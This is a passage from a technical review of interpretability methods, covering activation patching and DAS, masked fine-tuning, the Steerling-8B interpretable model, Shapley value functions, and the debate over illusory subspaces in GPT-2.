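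These experiments tested control over a model's text, not whether patching results become more accurate explanations. The diffusion model also processes each token separately, so it can't detect an unnatural combination of states at different positions. One advantage of patching is that the researcher knows exactly what changed. Denoising loses this advantage because it also alters other parts of the activation, and those changes may cause the effect on the output.

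### A penalty for unnatural swaps

Ordinary DAS trains its rotation only on the network's outputs. Grant and colleagues add a second goal, which is that the patched state should resemble natural states with the same meaning. For each swap, they work out what values the algorithm's variables should have afterwards. They then average natural activations from inputs where the variables have those values. In the price task, if a swap should make both "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound" true, the target is the average activation over prompts where both are true. They call this average, h(CL), a counterfactual latent vector, and the penalty is the counterfactual latent loss:

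L(CL) = ½ ‖ĥ − h(CL)‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h(CL))

L(total) = ε · L(CL) + L(DAS)

Here ĥ is the patched activation. The first term of L(CL) penalises the distance between ĥ and its target, and the second rewards ĥ for pointing in the same direction as the target. L(DAS) penalises outputs that differ from the algorithm's predictions, and ε sets the balance between the two losses. In the price experiment with the Llama-based model, a small ε reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

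Grant and colleagues also ran a test on synthetic data. They created ten classes from two features, one with two values and the other with five, added noise and 16 irrelevant dimensions, and trained a small network to predict the class. They then applied the penalty only to the directions that carry each variable, and dropped L(DAS). The divergence was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and intervention accuracy was 0.9988, compared with 0.997.

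The penalty also helped when they fitted the rotation on one group of classes and tested it on another. In a regression on 30 results, divergence during training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the unfamiliar group. This suggests that keeping states close to natural ones has some practical value, at least in a simple network whose features the researchers built in.

A smaller distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, as Grant and colleagues' toy network shows. The case 1 patch produced [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5], which is 0.5 away from the average class A vector, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]. Moving it nine tenths of the way there gives [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.05]. Unit 3 still outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.05 = 0.05, and the other two units output zero, so the network still answers A entirely because of a unit that it never uses on natural inputs. The case 2 patch was also 0.5 away from the average, but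 it activated no hidden unit.

The average can be a bad target, since the toy network doesn't classify the average class A vector as A. The loss also uses the researcher's algorithm to choose which natural activations to average. If the algorithm is wrong, the loss moves the patched states closer to the wrong target.

### Retraining, and why it explains another network

The idea of training a network on the change began with explanations that rank words or pixels by importance. Researchers commonly test such a ranking by deleting the top items and checking whether accuracy drops more than after random deletions. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues objected that accuracy may drop simply because the network was never trained on inputs with gaps. In their method, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), the researcher also deletes the top items from the training data, trains a new network on the altered data and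 measures its accuracy.

The new network has been trained on inputs with gaps, but it may work differently from the old one. For example, a classifier might use only the word "brilliant" to judge film reviews in which "brilliant" and "wonderful" usually occur together. An explanation correctly ranks "brilliant" first. If that word is deleted everywhere and the classifier is retrained, the new classifier learns to use "wonderful" and does just as well, so ROAR gives the correct explanation a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the method can't distinguish an unfaithful explanation from redundant data. A later version addresses this by removing words in stages and recalculating their importance each time, but it still tests retrained networks.

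*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) adds that retraining takes a lot of computation and that the pattern of gaps can leak the right answer to the new network. It requires that the model researchers measure be the model people use. ROAR breaks this rule by measuring a retrained network, so its result doesn't establish anything definite about explanations of the deployed model.

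### Making gaps normal in the deployed model

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar follow their own rule by preparing the deployed model for gaps in advance. They use RoBERTa, a language model that learned to fill in masked words. Such models usually see only 12 or 15% of tokens masked in training, and may forget how to handle masks when someone fine-tunes them for a new task. Testing a ranking requires masking anywhere from none of the tokens to all of them. Their procedure has three steps:

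1. *Fine-tune with masks.* In half of each batch of training examples, they mask a random share of the tokens, between 0 and 100%. They leave the other half whole, so that the model also learns to do its ordinary job. Hase and colleagues had earlier prepared models for a fixed number of masked tokens.
2. *Check that the masked inputs are normal.* They record how the model's internal activations vary on randomly masked validation examples, then test whether activations on inputs masked according to an explanation fit the same pattern.
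3. *Test the explanation.* They mask the top 10% of tokens, recalculate the ranking, mask another 10%, and so on. The explanation counts as faithful if performance falls below the level that random masking produces.

The second step matters because training on random masks doesn't guarantee that a deliberately chosen mask will be normal for the network. Random masking rarely removes exactly the most informative words and nothing else. The test can detect abnormal masked inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that the inputs are normal.

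Across 16 text classification datasets, explanations that work by masking words were generally more faithful than those based on gradients. This makes sense because masking no longer took the model outside its training distribution. The test also takes little enough compute that a researcher can search directly for the ranking that scores best on it, although the score is then no longer an independent check on that ranking.

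This approach removes one problem, but a network can still work differently on two kinds of input when both are normal for it. A classifier trained with masks might use "brilliant" when the word is present and fall back on "wonderful" when "brilliant" is masked. The small drop in accuracy would then understate how much the classifier relies on "brilliant" in whole reviews. Fine-tuning with masks may even encourage such fallbacks, because it rewards the model for answering correctly when words are missing.

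*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) presents models with measurable faithfulness as one way out of a long dispute. One camp explains networks after ordinary training, but has no control over whether faithful explanations are possible. The other trusts only networks designed for explanation, but the design usually makes just one part readable. For example, attention computes a simple weighted sum, but in older text classifiers the layers before it had already mixed the words together. The paper also suggests training models so that explanations of them become faithful, and building models that produce an explanation along with each answer. It warns that both camps have taken faithfulness for granted before, and that a new approach could repeat the mistake.

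### A language model built to be explained

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs applied this thinking to a whole language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that they trained from scratch. For an explanation to be causally faithful, they require three things:

- *Nativeness*: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
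- *Agreement*: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If Δ is the actual change in a logit and Δ̂ is the predicted change, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a set tolerance.
- *Validity*: the model's training covered this kind of intervention.

They add two conditions about meaning. Each variable's label must describe it accurately, and the variables must account for enough of the output. For example, a variable labelled "sports" that also encoded gender could satisfy the causal conditions and still mislead people.

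To supply the labels, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages, merged the tags into over 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to mark these concepts throughout the training text. Steerling then splits its state h just before the output layer into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of one vector for each known concept. The second, u, is a similar sum over about 100,000 "unknown" concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, the logit of a token y splits in the same way, where w(y) is that token's row of the unembedding matrix:

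logit(y) = w(y) · k + w(y) · u + w(y) · ε

Removing one concept's term while holding the rest fixed changes the logit by exactly the amount the formula predicts, so ξ can be zero.

That exactness doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. The residual makes the three parts add up to h even if they aren't, much as error terms guarantee that an attribution graph matches the original output. Subtracting *any* vector from h would also have a predictable effect, because only a linear layer follows. The concepts have a real role mainly because training randomly switched off the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so the model had to learn to work without it.

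By the end of this training, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the output by Guide Labs' measure. But this figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much the labelled ones contribute. The formula also starts from h, so it doesn't explain how the layers below computed each concept's strength. Steerling therefore still has the limitation that *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* found in earlier designs.

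Part of the case for validity in Steerling is that it is a diffusion language model trained to fill in masked tokens, so a masked word is a normal input. Guide Labs measures a word's influence by averaging the output's sensitivity along a straight line from the mask's embedding to the word's embedding. The paper describes this path as familiar to the model, but training covers only its two ends, because the model never receives a blend of a mask and a word. Masking the word outright would better meet the validity condition.

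### When a built-in concept was still an unnatural change

The first version of Steerling responded poorly to steering, even though its concepts were built in. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues added a concept's own vector to the model's hidden states and had a language model score the resulting text from 0 to 2. Steering scored higher than describing the concept in the prompt for the concept's presence (1.072 vs. 0.908), but lower for text quality (0.972 vs. 1.588). About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The researchers attributed the poor response to the fact that training had not included such injections.

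They then trained it on injections in four short phases during a further training run. One loss rewarded the model for activating the injected concept, and another for producing words typical of that concept. In a controlled comparison, these phases raised the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139 and the concept score from 1.208 to 1.244, with little change on ordinary benchmarks.

This supports the view that a network can learn to handle an intervention. It also shows that someone can know exactly what a vector stands for and still create a state that the model can't process well. However, the training also taught the model which response to give, so successful steering afterwards shows that the training worked, but is weaker evidence about how the model used the concept before.

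### The cost in performance

Guide Labs compared Steerling with other open models of similar size, most of which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent, with a different set of tests for each of the two columns.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
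| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling scored about 11% below the average of its competitors, which also included Gemma 7B at 60.4. Afterwards, it scored about 26% below the average of the other five. The models differ in data and compute as well as design, so we can't use these gaps to measure how much interpretability reduces performance.

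Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of compute. The module's penalty did not grow with scale. Loss fell slightly faster with the module as compute increased, probably because the module took up a disproportionate share of the smallest models. It made up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only 4% in Steerling. Concept detection and the match between concepts and related words also improved with scale. These results are encouraging for larger models, but the comparison measured prediction loss, not the skills that instruction tuning is supposed to bring out.

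Instruction tuning had a mixed effect on the explanations. The concepts' share of the output rose from 87.6% to 89.3%, but a measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts also rose, from 1.546 to 2.863. More overlap makes it harder to tell whether an output came from a known concept or an unknown one.

### What about networks that already exist?

Building Steerling doesn't show how an existing model reached an answer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues reply that explanations of ordinary networks have a deeper problem. Training can produce many networks that perform equally well but work differently, and even a perfect explanation describes only the one that training happened to produce. Explanations of two such networks can be opposite for the same input. Fixing the list of concepts and the meaning of "absent" before training at least keeps the form of the explanation the same from one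 training run to the next.

That is a good reason to build future models differently. But it strengthens the objection about existing models, because an explanation of Steerling is poor evidence about any other model if equally capable networks can work in different ways. People who rely on a particular network need to know how that network works, even if its mechanism is arbitrary.

Masked fine-tuning is a compromise because it starts from an existing model. It still changes the weights, so the explanations it supports describe the fine-tuned model. If the owner deploys that model, those explanations apply directly to the network in use. An outside auditor usually can't ask the owner to replace the original model. According to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, many companies are in a similar position because they use off-the-shelf models, even to assess loans and insurance risks,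 and lack the expertise to build their own.

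## The view that the right method depends on the question

People who can't retrain a network still have to choose between intervening on it and observing it. Some researchers think neither method is better in general, because the two answer different questions. The best-developed case for this view comes from a dispute over Shapley values, a popular way to divide a model's prediction among its input features. The dispute is about changes to inputs rather than internal states, but it involves the same problem in a form we can calculate by hand.

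### Two ways to leave a feature out

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a team's earnings. Let the players join one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as the players and the prediction as the earnings. With two features, the credit for the first is

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

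The value function v gives the model's expected output when we know only the features in the braces. The credits add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets a short list of fairness conditions. Even so, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, point out that many versions exist for models, because researchers connect the rule to the model and its data in different ways. A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so researchers have to fill the gap with something. They mostly use one of two value functions:

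- *Interventional*: keep the known values and draw the other features from their overall distribution, whatever the known values are. v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- *Observational*: draw the other features only from cases that match the known values. v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The two methods agree when the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the methods otherwise give features different credit, and they want researchers to report which one they used.

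### A model that ignores one of its inputs

An example is the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. The two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. In the case we want to explain, both features equal 1. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so there is a difference of 1 to divide between the two features.

| Known features | Interventional v | Observational v |
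|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when x₂ is the one known feature. The interventional function then draws x₁ from its whole distribution, which has a mean of 0. The observational function draws it from cases where x₂ = 1, and for standardised normal variables the mean of x₁ in those cases is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The interventional credits are

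φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the observational credits are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6

φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4

The interventional credits correctly describe what the model uses, since changing x₂ alone never changes the output. But someone who learns only that x₂ is 1 should raise their estimate of the output from 0 to 0.8, and the observational credits correctly reflect that information. Patching and probing can give different results in the same way when two activations vary together and later layers use only one of them.

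Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue for the interventional function. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, so leaving a feature out should mean breaking its link to the other features. They distinguish the numbers that enter the model from the real-world properties those numbers describe. Changing the model's input for income leaves its other inputs as they were, while giving someone a raise might change them too.

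Observational credits also depend on which features the researcher lists. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding an exact copy of a feature changes every feature's share. If we add a copy of x₂ to the example, x₁ joins first in a third of the orders and adds 1. In the rest it adds only 0.2, so its credit falls from 0.6 to about 0.47. x₂ and its copy, which the model ignores, together receive more than half of the credit.

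The interventional function has a different problem, which is that it can run the model on inputs that almost never occur. To calculate v({2}), we run the model on cases such as x₁ = −2 with x₂ = 1. When x₂ is 1, x₁ has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so −2 is almost five standard deviations from the mean. This does no harm here because we know that the formula is x₁ everywhere, but a trained network could produce any output on such an input. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two functions a "catch-22".

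### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each function suits some purposes. Interventional credits are true to the model because they go only to features the model uses, while observational credits are true to the data because features that carry the same information share the credit.

Their first example is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change after a rejection. They trained a logistic regression on data from the company LendingClub to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one.

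This result illustrates the point but barely tests it. In a linear model, the interventional credit for feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its weight and μᵢ its average. Setting the feature to its average lowers the output by exactly that amount, so the interventional ranking was certain to perform best. The result also shows only how the model responds to altered inputs, and a real applicant may be unable to change one feature without changing others.

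In the second application, a biologist is looking for the genes that affect how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by observational credit recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional credit. The biologist doesn't care which gene in a group the lasso happened to pick, so spreading the credit over the group is useful.

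However, interventional credits worked about as well once Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation took six hours, so even the biologist may not need observational credits. Being true to the data also differs from being faithful to the original network, since the biologist would willingly swap one model for another. Chen and colleagues say that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI.

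### How a model can hide its dependence on sex

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, deny that interventional credits are a safe guide even to the model. They call these credits "off-manifold", because the calculation combines features into inputs that lie away from the data. Suppose that a model f uses a person's sex, x₁, and that a function Ψ can work out x₁ from the other features. We can then build a second model:

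f̃(x₂, …, xₙ) = f(Ψ(x₂, …, xₙ), x₂, …, xₙ)

The two models give the same output for every real person, so they are equally biased. But the second does not use x₁, so its interventional credit for sex is zero.

Frye and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They trained a network on US census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when they switched the recorded sex. The new model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Its interventional credit for sex was zero, while the observational credits were similar for both models.

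In one sense, zero is the correct answer, because the penalty had taught the network not to respond to that input. But zero would mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether the model still treats men and women differently through other features. The observational credit is a reason to suspect this but doesn't prove it. In the example above, x₂ got a credit of 0.4 from a model that ignores it, and the correlated feature that the model relies on might be legitimate. Chen and colleagues likewise found that body mass index got observational credit in a mortality model they had trained without it, and they suggest using such credits to look for this kind of hidden bias.

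Another experiment by Frye and colleagues is harder to explain as two methods answering different questions. They generated data with 20 features that normally agree, apart from some noise. In 1% of cases, the first five features contradicted the rest, and a model learned to detect these outliers perfectly. A good explanation of an outlier should give the most credit to those five features. Interventional credits failed this test in a quarter of cases when there was very little noise, and in two thirds when there was more. Observational credits failed far less often. The interventional calculation mixed features from different cases, which produced new outliers, so it partly measured how the model reacts to contradictions the researchers had created.

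A dishonest developer can exploit this weakness. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, used records of criminal defendants to repeat an attack devised by Slack and colleagues. Their classifier relied only on race for realistic inputs and on irrelevant features for unrealistic ones. The interventional method ranked an irrelevant feature first more often than it ranked race first. The irrelevant features play the same role as a hidden pathway.

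Observational credits also failed on these records, because Taufiq and colleagues had made the irrelevant features correlate with race. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) also manipulated observational credits in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. They changed a biased income model, almost entirely on rare inputs, and cut its observational credit for sex by more than half.

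Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which intervenes on the known features but averages only over realistic combinations. They tried it on the model f = x₁ with a correlation of 0.85. It gave the unused feature more credit than the used one in 4% of cases, compared with over 30% for observational credits and none for interventional ones. When they altered the model only on unrealistic inputs, the figure rose to about 10% for ManifoldShap and over 50% for interventional credits. A stricter definition of "realistic" protects better against such changes but moves the credits further from the model's causal structure, so the researcher still has to choose how strict to be.

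### Changing the intervention changes the claim

The same issue arises inside a network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* treats the score from an intervention experiment as an average over two things that the researcher chooses:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1 for one trial. The method puts a confidence interval around θ that stays valid even if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops early. A claim about θ only makes sense once the researcher has stated D and Π. Similarly, the two Shapley value functions average the same model over different replacement values.

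One experiment in the paper used a network that recognises handwritten digits. A simplified version kept only the 256 units, out of 512 in one layer, whose activations varied most. In each trial, each of these units had a probability p of receiving its value from a different image, in both the original and the simplified network. The score was the share of trials in which the two networks predicted the same digit.

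| Probability of a swap, p | Average units swapped | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 26 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 0.689 |

With p = 0.1, 64 trials were enough to certify at 95% confidence that agreement was at least 0.90. With p = 0.5, none of the simplified networks in the experiment could be certified at that level. The original network and the simplification were the same in both cases, so neither result alone establishes how faithful the simplification is. A researcher who published only the first result would be making a claim only about mild interventions.

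Searching for failures can also change the claim without anyone noticing. If a researcher tries a damaging intervention twice as often as Π prescribes, the unweighted average describes a harsher set of interventions than Π does. The method corrects for this by giving each of those trials half the weight.

Certifying a score doesn't show that it measures the right thing. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, patching 3 heads from clean to corrupted prompts recovered 0.964 of the behaviour on average, and patching 13 heads recovered 0.972. Just over 100 trials were enough to certify a recovery of at least 0.90 for either set, but this doesn't establish which set is the network's ordinary mechanism. The paper itself says that it improves the estimate of a chosen causal quantity and leaves open whether an explanation captures the causal structure of interest.

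### Which question needs which evidence

Grant and colleagues already tie the harm of a divergence to the claim at stake, and Pearl's ladder ties claims to kinds of evidence. Applied to the purposes people usually have, the view comes to this:

| Question | Evidence it calls for | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Control: will this change make the network behave as I want? | Trials of that same change on the inputs the network will meet in use | The change has other effects in untested contexts |
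| Diagnosis: does a decision depend on sex? | Interventions on the recorded sex, and observation of whether outputs vary with sex through other features | Either kind alone misses one route |
| Prediction: what will the original network do on new inputs? | Forecasts that researchers compare with ordinary runs | The forecasts fail on unfamiliar inputs |
| Natural mechanism: how does the network ordinarily reach this answer? | Interventions showing that a pathway matters, and evidence that ordinary runs use it in the same way | The intervention works through a hidden pathway |

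If the goal is control, the altered state doesn't have to be natural, as long as the change works and has no bad side effects. If the goal is prediction, the forecast can come from either a patch or a probe, as in Huang and colleagues' comparison. The view settles the dispute in these two cases because both sides can check the result.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects the idea that there are several legitimate questions, arguing that explaining a prediction always means finding its causes. He says that observational credits treat each of two correlated features as if it caused the other, and then average the results. He regards unrealistic inputs as a practical problem that researchers can often reduce. But the 0.4 for x₂ is a mistake only if someone reads it as a causal effect. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*,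 treats observational credits as measures of information about the prediction, and says that the two functions estimate different quantities.

That answer works for the loan applicant and the biologist, who want different things. It doesn't work as well for natural mechanism, where Geiger and colleagues and Grant and colleagues both want to know how the original network computes its answers. Saying that the method depends on the question only restates their disagreement. Asking which explanation people find clearest doesn't help either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every missing feature independently, which makes unrealistic inputs more common.

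Chen and colleagues hope to avoid the choice by rewriting models in terms of independent features, for which the two value functions agree. If the variables inside a network were independent, patching would be safe under Grant and colleagues' theorem, but there would be less need for it. For variables that occur together, researchers still need a way to check whether the altered run used the network's ordinary pathways.

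## Whether successful interventions use the network's own mechanism

Grant and colleagues chose the weights of their example networks by hand, so those networks show only that a successful intervention can work through the wrong mechanism. Most of the evidence on whether this happens in trained language models concerns DAS, which searches a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions for directions that change the output as the researcher predicted.

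### A direction made of two halves

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how such a search can go wrong. Suppose a researcher patches along a single direction, a vector v of length 1, from prompt A into prompt B. If a and b are the activations on the two prompts, the DAS formula simplifies to

b(patched) = b + (v·a − v·b) v

The patch can change the answer only if the prompts differ along v (otherwise the bracket is zero) and the later layers respond to a change along v.

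It is natural to assume that a direction with both properties carries information that the network uses. But v can get each property from a different source:

v = (c + d) / √2

Here c and d are perpendicular directions of length 1. The direction c is *causally disconnected*: the prompts differ along it, but it lies in the null-space of whatever reads the activation. The direction d is *dormant*: it could change the output, but it has the same value on both prompts. Because d cancels out, v·a − v·b equals (c·a − c·b)/√2. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, then Wc = 0 and the result is

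W b(patched) = W b + ½ (c·a − c·b) W d

The size of the change from patching along v comes from c, which has no effect on the network's output. The change affects the output through d, along which activations don't vary on natural inputs. Patching along c or d alone therefore has no effect. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the two is the most effective, because the effect is proportional to cos α · sin α, where α is the angle between v and c, and this product is largest at 45°.

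They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input. With v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a patch from input 5 into input 1 works like this:

1. The hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
2. They differ by 4/√2 along v.
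3. Adding 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0), to the second activation gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Copying the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is again 5. Someone who looked only at the output couldn't tell which of the two directions normally carries the input.

### The same effect in GPT-2

A transformer MLP can have many disconnected directions, which are directions in its neurons' activation space that don't affect its output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so the disconnected directions span at least three quarters of the activation space's dimensions.

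Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the John and Mary task. Wang and colleagues had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, which the Name Mover Heads in layers 9 to 11 use to choose a name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups but contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for one direction that carries the signal, first in the neurons of this MLP and then in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on names, places, objects and a sentence template not used in training.

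The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A 100% reduction makes the two logits equal, and a larger reduction makes the wrong name's logit higher.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
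| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference, but patching all of the MLP's neurons slightly strengthened the preference. The direction lost most of its effect without its null-space part, even though that part can't affect the output by itself. This is the result expected from the algebra if the direction is a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

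The direction DAS found in the residual stream was faithful, unlike the misleading one it found elsewhere. It kept most of its effect in the same test, which here used the null-space of the query matrices that help determine what the Name Movers attend to. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive.

In another test, the researchers gave an MLP random weights, trained DAS on its neurons, and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. The effect was even stronger than in the trained MLP, so the misleading direction seems to exist because of where the MLP is in the network, not because of anything it learned. Using more directions didn't solve the problem. A set of 100 directions in the trained MLP removed 62% of the preference, but only 17% when the researchers patched the null-space and readable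 parts separately.

A conference version of the paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) reports a similar result for facts in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained a direction so that patching along it would make the model give the other fact's answer, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. The patches often worked, but they failed when their null-space parts were removed. Every such patch has an equivalent rank-one weight edit, so successful edits may work the same way.

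Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in any MLP between two components when one passes a signal to the other through the residual stream. The MLP's output matrix can usually write in any direction, including the one that carries the signal. Its neurons also receive the signal from the residual stream, so some combination of their activations will differ between the prompts. The argument is plausible, but they tested it on only two tasks.

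### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that these directions are facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. On ordinary inputs, a network's activations vary along many directions, including some that have no effect on the next layer (the null space). An accurate description of how a network represents a concept may therefore have a null-space part, and finding one is not evidence of a mistake.

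To show this, they apply the null-space test to the third unit of the tiny network, which both sides agree is the right one. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the whole direction raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching along only the second part raises it to 1.8, a fifth of the full increase, so the test would reject the correct direction.

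However, this result depends on using a vector that is too short. The patching formula is for vectors of length 1, and the readable part has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. This closes the gap, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the gap larger. The rescaled vector is about (0, 0.89, 0.45). The two activations differ by 1.79 along it, and the output changes by 2.24 per unit of movement, so the output rises by 4 and the patch has its full effect.

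This correction doesn't show that the null-space test works, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same readable part after rescaling and also passes. The tiny network has one output and therefore only one readable direction, so any direction that affects the output will pass. We can't use this network to judge how well the test works in GPT-2 small, where up to 768 dimensions are readable.

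The example does support Wu and colleagues' broader point about natural states. Every natural state of the tiny network has the form (x, 0, x), so even the correct patch creates a state that no input produces, (1, 0, 5). The mismatch is harmless here because no later computation uses the first unit.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments:

- *Few answers changed.* The direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% right. In a different task and model, DAS had given them accuracies of around 85%. They therefore see the 4.2% as a failure to find anything.
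- *The main measure can mislead.* If a patch lowered the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it would remove about 50% of the preference without changing the answer.
- *Some of the evidence is correlational.* Makelov and colleagues used plots of activations to argue that the readable part was dormant, but such plots don't establish what causes the output.
- *The fact experiment invited overfitting.* Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it only had to produce the other answer. Many directions could do that without revealing how the model stores facts.

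Overfitting is the strongest objection, and according to the conference version itself, the effect seems greatest when DAS overfits a small dataset. But overfitting can't easily explain the result on the John and Mary task, where the test set used new names and a new template.

The objections about measurement are weaker. The average logit difference was about 3.3, and removing 46.7% of it would reduce the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Wu and colleagues' own results also show why counting flipped answers can be too strict. When they trained DAS on each layer 8 head separately, accuracy was 0% for every head, including two that Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the signal. Wu and colleagues concluded that the signal is spread over several heads rather than absent. Similarly, the MLP direction could have a real effect and still flip few answers.

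Their other measurements largely agree with Makelov and colleagues'. A direction in the residual stream had an accuracy of about 11% before layer 8 and 70% after it. Accuracy was 48% for the output of that layer's attention heads, so attention seems to add most of the signal.

### Where the two sides still differ

Both sides accept the direction in the residual stream and think the layer 8 MLP matters little to the task. They disagree about what a successful patch in that MLP would mean. Wu and colleagues would treat it as interesting evidence of "latent causal structure", whereas Makelov and colleagues want to know which route the network ordinarily takes. In Grant and colleagues' terms, the patch may reveal *a* pathway but not *the* pathway the network ordinarily uses. More experiments won't settle which one a researcher should look for.

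They also disagree about the units of explanation. If we rotate the axes of the tiny network's hidden space so that one axis points along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the network appears to copy its input to that axis and read the answer from it. The other two axes become a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues concede that the choice of axes determines which direction counts as the illusion in this example. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies its input in two different ways.

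The same reinterpretation is possible for a real MLP, which might contain two directions that carry the signal and normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, since it would imply that almost every MLP between two communicating components contains such a pair. Their argument assumes that MLPs and attention heads are meaningful units. The experiment with random weights is a good reason to agree with them here, because training can't have put a cancelling pair into an untrained MLP. Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, is an author of both the conference version and the reply, so the two camps overlap.

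Neither paper measures how often successful interventions use the wrong mechanism. To do that, researchers need networks in which they know the right answer.

### Planting hidden pathways

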